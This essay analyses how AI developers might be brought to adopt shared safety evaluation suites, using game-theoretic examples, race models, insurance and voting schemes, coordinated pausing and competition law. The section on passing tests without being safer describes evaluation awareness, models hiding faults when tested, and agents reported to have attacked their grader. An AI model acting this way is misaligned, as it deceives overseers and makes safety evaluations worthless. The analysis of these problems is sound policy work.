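Chan and colleagues advised releasing a secure routing protocol in stages, each useful enough to justify the effort of adopting it. For an evaluation suite, that would mean starting with the software and the tests. Developers could then agree on how to report results, let outsiders check them, and finally accept a duty to act on them.

AILuminate already lets a developer work through the public practice prompts in private and fix what it finds before asking for an official grade. For its draft test of resistance to attack, MLCommons concentrates on models with publicly available weights and publishes the results without naming the models. Both arrangements let people find problems with a model or with the test before anyone's reputation depends on the result.

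A neutral owner can also help a suite move from private use to public comparison. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose other tools include Inspect, so that people across the industry will see the results as neutral. A rival can use Petri privately without caring much who owns it, but would have good reason to object if a competitor controlled the test used for a public ranking.

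Some made-up figures show what could go wrong. Suppose there are five developers, and the software and tests are worth $2 million more than they cost to each developer that uses them. Reporting and outside checking cost another $2 million and bring in $1 million for each other developer that joins. The duty to act costs $3 million more than it brings in, whatever the others do. If *k* others have adopted, the net gain in millions of dollars from each stage, and from the whole suite as a single package, is

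| Others who have adopted (*k*) | Software and tests | Reporting and checking | Duty to act | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

If the suite is offered in stages, every developer adopts the software and tests. They may also adopt reporting and checking if they can coordinate, but none accepts the duty. Offering the suite as a single package makes adoption much harder to start, because a developer gains only if all four others join. Once all five have joined, however, they have all accepted the duty and none wants to leave.

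Releasing the useful parts first therefore makes adoption easier to start, but may leave nothing to offer developers in return for accepting the duty. Ozment and Schechter instead suggested bundling an unattractive Internet protocol with something people want. It is too late to do this with Inspect or Petri, because anyone can download them for free. Comparable results and a respected certificate are easier to withhold, so they could be offered only to developers that accept a duty. In the example, reporting and checking are worth $2 million to each developer once all five take part, so each would still gain if the duty cost less than that. The duty might require a developer to explain publicly why it was releasing a model that had failed, but not to delay the release.

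Apollo needed no standards body to adopt Inspect, but developers are already making joint plans for the parts that are harder to adopt alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and settle how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made.

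Developers who adopt only the software and tests may still find more faults than before, which is worthwhile. The danger is nominal adoption, in which a company advertises that it uses a well-known suite but publishes no results and changes nothing when a model does badly. Even a published grade can mislead. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the people building AILuminate's predecessor found a series of problems that could give users a false sense of safety, and that work on AILuminate itself revealed many more.

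MLCommons requires a developer that advertises a grade to sell the same system it tested, with the same safeguards, and to describe any altered version as untested. If the developer breaks these rules, MLCommons can correct the record publicly, restrict the use of its trademarks or ban the system permanently. The owner of a free suite could control the use of the suite's name in the same way. Anyone could run the tests, but only developers that publish their results and accept outside checks could advertise that they have adopted the suite.

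## What changes when the adopters compete with one another?

In the five-developer example, a developer's decision to run the suite never affects which company a customer buys from. But real developers sell similar products to many of the same customers, so a developer that releases late can lose business to a rival.

### Business lost to rivals

Take the members-only case, in which only adopters gain from each other's adoption, and suppose that each adopter loses business worth *t* to every rival that has not adopted. The rival gains the same amount. If *k* of the other four have adopted, then 4 − *k* have not, so at a cost of 3 an adopter gets

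2 + *k* − 3 − (4 − *k*)*t*

A developer that stays out gets *kt*, the business it takes from the *k* adopters. The net gain from adopting is the difference:

*g*(*k*) = *k* − 1 − 4*t*

If the suite costs only 1.5, the net gain is *k* + 0.5 − 4*t*.

Rivalry reduces a developer's gain from adopting by 4*t*, however many others have already adopted. At first, an adopter loses business to the many rivals that have stayed out. Later, few such rivals remain, but a developer that adopts gives up the business it was taking from earlier adopters.

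| *t* | Lone adopter's net gain at a cost of 1.5 | Other adopters needed at a cost of 1.5 | Other adopters needed at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −3.5 | 4 | Never worthwhile |

The cheap suite spreads without outside help when developers don't compete, but if they do and *t* is above 0.125, no developer adopts it alone. That threshold is $125,000 of business for each rival, a trivial amount for a frontier developer, so even a suite that pays for itself can fail to get a first adopter.

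If the cost is 3 and *t* is above 0.75, no developer would adopt even if the other four had. If all five adopted, each would get 3, because none would lose business to an untested rival. But a developer that then dropped the suite would get 4*t*, which is more than 3. Rivalry thus turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though outsiders learn nothing from the tests.

But *t* is negative if customers prefer tested models, because an adopter then takes business from rivals that haven't adopted. If *t* is below −0.25, a lone adopter gains even at the full cost of 3, so no critical mass is needed. The same threshold applies in the public case, where the net gain is −1 − 4*t*. A strong enough customer preference would therefore solve that prisoner's dilemma, even though signing up more companies could not.

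Internet providers also compete, so competition alone does not explain why AI might be different. In Gill and colleagues' simulation, providers that adopted secure BGP took paying traffic from those that had not, so *t* was negative and competition helped the protocol spread. AT&T put very little traffic at risk when it began rejecting invalid routes, so its *t* was probably close to zero.

What an adopter loses need not equal what its rival gains. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's paper, distinguishes a company's exposure to others' failure to cooperate from the advantage it could get by not cooperating itself. If an adopter loses *e* to each non-adopter, and a non-adopter gains *a* from each adopter, the net gain at a cost of 3 is

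*g*(*k*) = *k* − 1 − (4 − *k*)*e* − *ka*

Suppose *e* is 1. If *a* is also 1, *g*(4) is −1, so a developer would leave even when everyone else had adopted. If *a* is 0, *g*(4) is 3 and nobody would leave. Advantage therefore makes a standard hard to keep, but nobody would start even without it, because exposure keeps *g*(0) at −5.

As OpenAI points out, a manufacturer gains little by departing from the USB standard, because its connectors would no longer fit most devices. By contrast, an AI developer that skips a suite of safety tests is cut off from customers only if those customers, or a government, refuse to use untested models.

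### The race to the top

Anthropic has long hoped that *t* is negative. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company set out to show that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

Anthropic's caution has not prevented it from succeeding commercially. Karpf (2026), who argues against industry self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters behind it and a stock market listing on the way. But its customers may have chosen it because they think its models are better at their work, not because of its caution. A better test would be to see which model customers choose when two are equally capable and only one has been through a safety suite.

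The theoretical case is stronger for faults that cost customers money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build products on one developer's language model. For instance, a travel agency's chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. An agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals.

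The effect can be large. Suppose two firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and each unit costs them 40% of the most that any customer would pay. If safety work cuts one firm's cost to 30% of that maximum, Tsoy's formula implies that its profit, before the cost of the work, rises by 49% and its rival's falls by 11%. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes such firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

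This is less encouraging for frontier developers, because they are the suppliers in Tsoy's model. A supplier may spend too little on safety because its fees do not fully reflect what its safety work is worth to the firms that use its AI. The main version has only one supplier, so it cannot show whether one frontier developer would take customers from another by testing more. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of most frontier safety frameworks.

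The lack of published safety results suggests that *t* is not strongly negative. Suppose five developers have models that deserve safety scores of 1 to 5, and customers assume that any developer without a published score has the average score of those that haven't published. At first that average is 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average for the rest falls to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the developer with 2, leaving only the worst unpublished. If customers cared about the scores and reasoned this way, nearly every developer would publish, but Stanford HAI found that most such results were missing. The scores may be too close together to matter, but either way, customers do not seem to penalize developers much for not publishing.

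The companies seem to think that *t* is positive for delays. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, even if it reduced growth. In his essay that month, Amodei said that limiting the pace of progress needed coordination across the industry, and that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of its advantage.

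The sign of *t* therefore probably depends on the measure. It is most likely to be negative for tests that catch everyday errors, because customers notice the improvement and pay for it. It is probably positive for anything that delays a release. Most customers would notice no benefit from a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, so the test's commercial effect depends on how long it takes.

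### Models of a race

In the five-developer example, *t* is a fixed amount of business. Other researchers have modelled races in which developers compete for a large prize and risk a disaster. In an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), each developer makes a single, final decision, and the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Askell and colleagues discuss the same problem without a formal model.

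*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers that each work either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs money and is slower. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and they share it if they tie. But a developer that wins by working unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

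One of their examples makes unsafe work 50% faster. If the chance of disaster is 50%, their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| Developer's choice | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Work safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Work unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. At this speed, the developers' individual and joint interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers who copy whatever strategy succeeds end up working safely anyway. Below it, both get higher payoffs if they both work unsafely than if they both work safely. That last result leaves out harm to anyone else, because the model counts only the developers' own payoffs.

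Han and colleagues then let the two developers make a conditional commitment to work safely, which takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside body can slow the offender down. A developer that never made the commitment faces no penalty. Under these rules, voluntary commitments had good results in all the short races studied, and they improved safety more than punishment alone in the range where the developers' interests conflict. But this depends on someone noticing a broken commitment and being able to punish it.

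Rivals may also hold back without promising to if a disaster would ruin them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster may occur at any moment and end both firms' profits for good.

Whether firms benefit from holding back depends on how much growth they give up. Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race at full speed, and that safety research advances half as fast. If both firms slow down to keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth but also a risk of losing everything. If that risk is constant, the firms prefer holding back together to racing together when the annual rate of disaster is above 5%.

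Even if both firms prefer joint restraint, they may not achieve it, because each can still gain on the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms base their choices on the current state of the race, they race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either can happen, much as in a stag hunt. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both favour restraint. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. This is a good reason to share test results even if customers ignore them.

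*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the gap between racing and restraint. It considers three developers deciding how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A faster developer has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of what the industry has at stake, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

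Gan studies the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of this difference comes from the fear of losing the prize.

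In the model, if one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would accomplish little, and Gan partly supports this, but an 18-percentage-point reduction would still be large.

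These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main version. The model also leaves out the money developers earn from customers during the race.

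Safety measures can also encourage developers to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, but only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits their speed. A shared evaluation suite could have the same effect if good results make developers more willing to hurry.

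Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate reward, but made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

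The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. General attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Companies with boards and lawyers may also behave differently from individuals in a short game. Still, if developers do react to each other in this way, a leader that visibly takes care could influence its rivals, while a developer that has fallen behind would be harder to persuade.

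### Benefits that go to other people

A developer that prevents a disaster may keep little of the benefit. Suppose running the test suite gives a developer a 1% chance of preventing an accident that would cost each of the five developers $200 million and the public $5 billion. On average, the tests save the developer that runs them $2 million, its four rivals $8 million in total, and the public $50 million. If the tests cost $3 million, the developer loses $1 million on average by running them, even though they save everyone together $60 million.

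One company's accident can harm the whole industry. OpenAI lists this among the conditions that favour cooperation, and notes that the nuclear power industry created a private regulator after the accident at Three Mile Island. In the example, the shared loss gives a developer no additional reason to test, because its share is already part of the $2 million. The shared loss mainly gives a reason to want rivals to test, since the developer saves $2 million whenever one of them does. So a developer worried about other companies' accidents may prefer common rules to going first.

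Published test results can help rivals fix the same flaws and give their sales staff a bad score to quote. If the tests also show what a model can do, rivals may learn which abilities are worth copying. A network that publishes a routing record reveals much less, because the record only confirms which network may announce its addresses.

However, Gan finds that complete sharing can slow a race. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is an extreme case, and real companies would publish late or keep some findings to themselves. A developer that published everything alone would give away its lead, so full openness also needs an agreement.

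### Passing the test without being safer

In an online discussion of AI safety standards, Krier asked what the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like for advanced AI. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer could do something similar, deliberately or by accident, by training a model on examples that closely resemble the safety tests. The model may then pass those tests but fail slightly different ones.

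Competition makes training for the test more tempting. If customers compare scores, a developer can gain business by doing so, and its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Private prompts, such as those MLCommons keeps for official grading, make this harder but don't prevent it, since a developer can train on public prompts of the same kind.

A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody trained it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it reduces what a lone adopter gains as well as what the public learns. In the example, finding faults with the suite is worth $2 million to the developer, and the cheap version of the suite costs $1.5 million. If the model recognises a quarter of the tests and hides its faults in those tests, the benefit falls to $1.5 million and the developer no longer gains by adopting alone, even with no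 rivals.

AI agents can even attack the test used to evaluate them. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also tried to hack into the "grader" that was judging their performance. Internet engineers rarely have this problem, because routers don't try to deceive the people measuring them.

Companies can also mislead people about their testing by adopting a standard in name only. The closest equivalent in Han and colleagues' model is a player who promises to work safely but doesn't, hoping to exploit careful players who insist on a promise.

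Customers who prefer tested models can make nominal adoption more attractive. Suppose a developer can pretend to run the suite for $200,000, and customers can't tell the difference. Pretending then attracts the same business as real testing, so *t* doesn't affect the choice between them. Leaving *t* aside, real testing that costs $3 million loses $1 million after counting the value of the faults it finds, so pretending is $800,000 better. If real testing costs $1.5 million, it gains $500,000 and is $700,000 better than pretending. Competition over safety can therefore lead developers to pretend to test, unless the tests are worth their cost to the developer or somebody checks.

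For many Internet protocols, outsiders can measure whether a network complies. For example, they can test whether it rejects invalid routes by announcing one and seeing whether traffic follows it. But they usually can't tell how carefully an AI company ran a test, how many times it tried, or whether a bad result changed its plans.

Recent voluntary commitments leave plenty of room for companies to adopt them in name only. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results.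 The auditors could make it harder for companies to pretend to comply, but the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the findings, so a company that did very little could look much like one that did a lot.

### Time and the example of the web

Internet protocols had years to spread. IPv6 took about three decades to reach half of Google's users, and the web had existed for more than twenty years before most of its traffic was encrypted. If each of five AI developers waited six months to see how the previous adopter fared, the last would adopt two years after the first. By then, in Gan's main scenario, the developers would already have raced through the most dangerous period. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the entire Internet.

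A small group of companies can adopt a standard much faster than the whole Internet can, though. OpenAI began supporting Anthropic's Model Context Protocol within about four months of its release. But that protocol made OpenAI's products more useful and did not require the company to delay anything.

Participants in the discussion where Krier commented also argued about whether the web is a good precedent for AI safety standards. One doubted that standards could regulate transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. This participant argued that safety would probably take more than any standard required, and that a standard might slow the most responsible developers while a careless one ignored it and won the race. In the five-developer example, this is a worry that *t* is positive and large.

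Someone who worked on standards replied that the web depends on them. Different companies' browsers can all display the same pages because they share standards, whereas two companies' systems dominate mobile phones and use different programming languages. The respondent was also less worried about companies ignoring AI standards, because the leading companies would be under public scrutiny and would want to be seen taking part.

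The sceptic was not persuaded, objecting that web protocols had contained many security flaws and that engineers had often improved them only after something went wrong. The respondent answered that AI would go wrong too, and that perfect security was impossible with or without standards. The two eventually agreed that standards could help with security, but did not agree on whether standards would help make advanced AI do what people want.

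The web is a weak precedent for the voluntary adoption of AI safety standards. A browser that ignored web standards would fail to display many pages, and its users would switch to another. A developer that ignores a suite of safety standards does not lose customers in this way. The web's history of repairs also offers little reassurance if a single AI failure could be catastrophic.

Encrypted messaging, which the respondent also mentioned, is a better example. WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Skype and Google Messages all adopted the encryption method developed for the app Signal. Compatibility does not explain their choice, because they did not need the method to exchange messages with each other. The respondent said they chose it because it had proved secure and reliable. It also saved each company from designing its own, much as Inspect saved Apollo from building features it needed. Rivals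 can therefore share a safety measure that does not connect their products, at least when it takes less work than the alternative and doesn't delay a release.

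## Which arrangements make it safer to adopt first?

The first developer to run a shared evaluation suite can lose money even if every developer would gain once all had joined. Someone else can take on that risk, or the developers can agree that nobody has to start until enough of them have signed up. Whether either approach works depends largely on whether companies that stay out also benefit from the others' tests.

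### Insuring the first adopter

In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos suggests offering insurance to adopters. A developer that buys the insurance has to adopt the standard. If too few others follow, the insurer pays the developer slightly more than the cost of adopting.

Take the members-only version of the five-developer example, in which only adopters benefit from each other's adoption. At a cost of $3 million, a lone adopter loses $1 million. The insurer doesn't have to refund the full $3 million, because the developer still gains $2 million by finding faults in its own model. Suppose that the insurance costs $100,000 and guarantees an adopter a result of at least $200,000 before that fee. In millions of dollars, a developer's choices are then worth

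| Others who have adopted (*k*) | Stay out | Adopt with insurance | Adopt without insurance | Insurer pays each insured adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.9 | 3 | 0 |

Adopting with insurance is always better than staying out, so each developer can expect its four rivals to adopt. It then does better to adopt without insurance, because it gets 3 instead of 2.9. All five therefore adopt without insurance, and the insurer pays nothing. Avramopoulos proves that his version of the scheme has this result in any stag hunt.

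The offer of insurance can be enough to lead people to adopt. Avramopoulos similarly argues in *On incremental deployability* that the mere possibility of making a binding commitment can lead people to adopt.

The insurer still needs enough money to make the offer believable. In the table, its worst outcome is to insure one developer that no other developer follows, which costs it $1.1 million after the fee. It could lose much more on a measure that delays a release, because it would have to cover lost sales too. It would also have to check what adoption cost and whether the developer adopted the measure. Salaries and computing bills are fairly easy to check, but it is hard to tell how many customers left because a model came out three weeks late.

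Insurance works badly in the public case, where outsiders benefit too and adopting always leaves a developer $1 million worse off than staying out. If the insurer pays only when too few adopt, the payments stop once all five have joined, and developers start to leave. Keeping them would take a permanent subsidy of slightly more than $1 million per developer each time it ran the suite, or over $5 million a round. The subsidy might be justified, since universal adoption is worth $15 million to the five developers and possibly far more to the public. But each developer would rather the others paid, so the money would probably have to come from a government or a charity.

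### A vote that binds everyone or nobody

Avramopoulos also proposes a vote. Each developer can vote for adoption, and if all of them do, they must all adopt. Any developer that then fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. If one developer doesn't vote, the others can do as they like, and the organiser doesn't reveal who voted.

In the members-only case, a developer that votes and waits for the outcome gets 3 if the vote passes and 0 if it fails, while a developer that stays out gets 0. Voting can therefore help a developer but can't hurt it, and nobody has to put up money to insure the adopters. Avramopoulos compares the scheme to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where people pay what they have pledged only if a project reaches its target.

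Voting may still fail to bring about adoption, because if two developers are certain not to vote, the others' votes make no difference and they have no positive reason to vote. Nobody adopting is still a Nash equilibrium, although Avramopoulos considers it less likely than without a vote because a developer no longer loses anything by moving away from it. He concludes that insurance has the stronger theoretical guarantee but that a vote may be more attractive in practice.

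He also accepts that a unanimous vote is unrealistic in a group of thousands, where somebody will make a mistake, and that a large enough majority would work. Three votes are enough in the members-only case. The three adopters would get 1 each, and the remaining two would then gain by joining.

Avramopoulos designed the vote for stag hunts, but a unanimous vote can help in the public case too. If the others adopt only when everyone votes to adopt, a developer that refuses has nobody to free-ride on, so it gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get by voting with the rest. After the vote, a developer that drops the suite loses 3 in the members-only case, even without a penalty. In the public case it gains 1, so the penalty has to be more than 1, and somebody has to notice that the developer has stopped.

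The White House accord of September 2026 partly resembled such a vote, because the leaders of six companies signed it together and none had to go first. But as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, President Trump described it as "morally binding", and it has no penalties. A joint signature may be enough for measures that each company wants to keep once the others have adopted them, but it is much less useful when a company would gain by quietly dropping a measure.

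### How many members an agreement needs

Avramopoulos's unanimous vote is an extreme example of a minimum participation rule, under which an agreement binds nobody until a set number of parties have joined. With a lower minimum, no single company can block the agreement, but some companies can benefit without joining.

Suppose *m* developers join in the public case. Each member gets 2 from its own tests and 1 from each of the other *m* − 1 members, and gives up 3, which leaves *m* − 2. An outsider gets *m*.

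| Members (*m*) | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | – | 15 |

The smallest group whose members gain has three developers. If the rule requires three, no member leaves, because leaving would end the agreement and the member would get 0 instead of 1. A fourth developer doesn't join, because it would get 2 as a member and gets 3 outside. Every developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, and if they all wait for others to join, the agreement never starts.

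A rule that all five developers must join gives each of them 3 and leaves no outsiders, but a single refusal blocks the agreement. The threat to abandon the agreement if one developer refuses is also hard to believe, because the other four could still get 2 each by going ahead without it. A developer that expects them to do this will refuse, since it would then get 4 instead of 3.

Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because no world government can force countries to keep a treaty, he looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the public case, a group of three passes this test if the remaining two would give up when one left. Groups of four and five fail, because the remaining members would carry on and the one that left would be better off. Barrett found that self-enforcing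 treaties could attract many countries only when cooperation added little. That is discouraging for AI safety, where developers may be most tempted to free ride on the most valuable measures.

However, companies can sign contracts that a court will enforce, which countries mostly can't do. If all five developers sign a contract with a large enough penalty for leaving, none will leave afterwards. But any developer can still refuse to sign, and the contract would be harder to enforce against a developer in another country.

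### Pausing together

Agreeing to run tests is easier than agreeing on what to do when a model fails them. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that all frontier developers respond together. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities would stop training and releasing it. Other developers would learn of the failure, stop work on similar models, restrict access to those already on sale, and stop publishing related research. Work would resume only after somebody had analysed the danger and the developers had put adequate safeguards in place.

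A company can report a dangerous result without falling behind because its rivals have to pause too. But this means that developers whose models passed also have to pause. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is about a 41% chance that at least one fails. If all five count as similar, each developer faces a pause in about 41% of rounds instead of 10%. Alaga and Schuett see an advantage here, because developers would want to share safety research that helped their rivals pass. However, developers would also have a stronger reason to want easy tests.

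Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, developers publish their results and pause only because of public pressure. They like this version least, because money, prestige or national interests may outweigh the pressure, and even one developer that ignores it might cause severe harm.

Developers could instead sign a contract that requires them to pause, with financial penalties for those that don't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could also make pausing a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would agree to a binding contract, and they point out that a company could keep working and pay the penalty. They suggest tying penalties to revenue to discourage this.

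In the version they find particularly promising, every developer contracts with the same auditor. The auditor runs the tests, tells the other developers when a model fails, and decides when they can resume work after a pause. The developers would not have to monitor each other or agree on whether a model was safe. But a pause could cost them billions of dollars, and they may not want to give one auditor that much power.

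Alaga and Schuett would like the law to eventually require both the tests and the pauses. A regulator could enforce the rules on every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that would never volunteer. But laws take time to pass, developers may lobby to weaken them, and terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to define.

Alaga and Schuett also raise objections to the idea as a whole. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or a trailing company might do so to catch up. Developers could keep improving their algorithms during a pause, which could lead to a sudden jump in abilities when large-scale training resumed. A developer could also train its models to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor examined. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

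One of their answers is less convincing now than it was in 2023, when they thought it unlikely that a pause would let Chinese companies catch up in a meaningful way, partly because American developers would not pause for long enough. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, has since testified that the American lead over foreign models fell from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A pause of a few months that left out Chinese developers could now use up most of that lead.

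### Benefits for adopters only

A benefit that only adopters receive can solve the public case without a contract between rivals. If everyone who runs the suite gets something extra worth more than $1 million, each developer gains by adopting, whatever the others do. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett considers this an important reason for the treaty's success.

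Governments and large companies could do this by buying AI systems only from developers that have run the suite. Suppose such contracts bring in $5 million of profit in each round, and the developers that qualify share it equally. In the public case, the net gain from adopting in millions of dollars becomes

*g*(*k*) = 5/(*k* + 1) − 1

Under a purchasing rule, the first developer to adopt gains $4 million, the second gains $1.5 million, the fourth gains $250,000, and the fifth breaks even. The rule therefore rewards the first adopter most, and it may cost little for a buyer that was going to purchase an AI system anyway. The main disadvantage is that the buyer has few suppliers to choose from until more developers adopt.

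Visa and Mastercard used their position to require online merchants to encrypt their sites, and ports can turn away oil tankers that don't meet safety standards. No large buyer seems to have made a shared suite of AI safety tests a condition of purchase. A government would be well placed to start, since it also has a reason to care about harms to people other than the buyer.

Legislatures could offer a legal safe harbour, which protects a company from some claims if it has followed a standard. Texas took a step in this direction in 2025 with an AI law that lets a company defend itself against some claims by the state if it found the problem through its own testing or followed a recognised risk framework. But a safe harbour also protects a company when the tests miss something. If people harmed by a model can't sue, its developer has less reason to look for dangers that the tests don't cover.

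Insurers could charge adopters less for ordinary liability insurance. An adopter would benefit from this discount every year, whereas Avramopoulos's insurance pays only when too few rivals follow. No insurer is publicly known to offer a discount for running a shared suite.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members. Each new member may have seen attacks that the others haven't, so joining becomes more valuable as membership grows. The Forum could use this incentive by admitting only developers that run a shared suite.

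But withholding this information from other companies could harm the members too. Just Security discusses distillation, in which a company copies the abilities of another company's model by training its own model on the other's answers. If several American companies have comparable models, a foreign developer may need access to only one of them. A company without the shared warnings could then be the weak point for all of them. Purchasing contracts are a better reward, because denying a company a contract doesn't make its model easier to copy.

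### What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what rivals can agree to do together. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by examining how an agreement harms and helps competition.

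An agreement to use the same tests would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, because a court could see it as rivals limiting what they sell. Safety may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected the public from unsafe work.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that a joint commitment to pause could break this rule, and that even talking to rivals about plans to pause might do so. Article 101 does allow some restrictive agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. Companies have to judge for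 themselves whether they meet these conditions, and they take the risk of being wrong.

Insurance probably carries the least legal risk of the arrangements described here, because each developer deals only with the insurer. A vote to run common tests is probably defensible too, but a vote to hold back models may not be. Alaga and Schuett expect separate contracts with a common auditor to avoid the legal problem, though they stress that they are not competition lawyers. Using an auditor does not remove all the risk, because American courts have sometimes found an illegal agreement among rivals that communicated through a shared business partner.

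They also advise developers to make their commitments independently, avoid sharing commercially sensitive information, and not retaliate against companies that refuse to take part. The advice against retaliation makes it harder for developers to reserve benefits for adopters, but a single customer that decides on its own what to buy doesn't have this problem.

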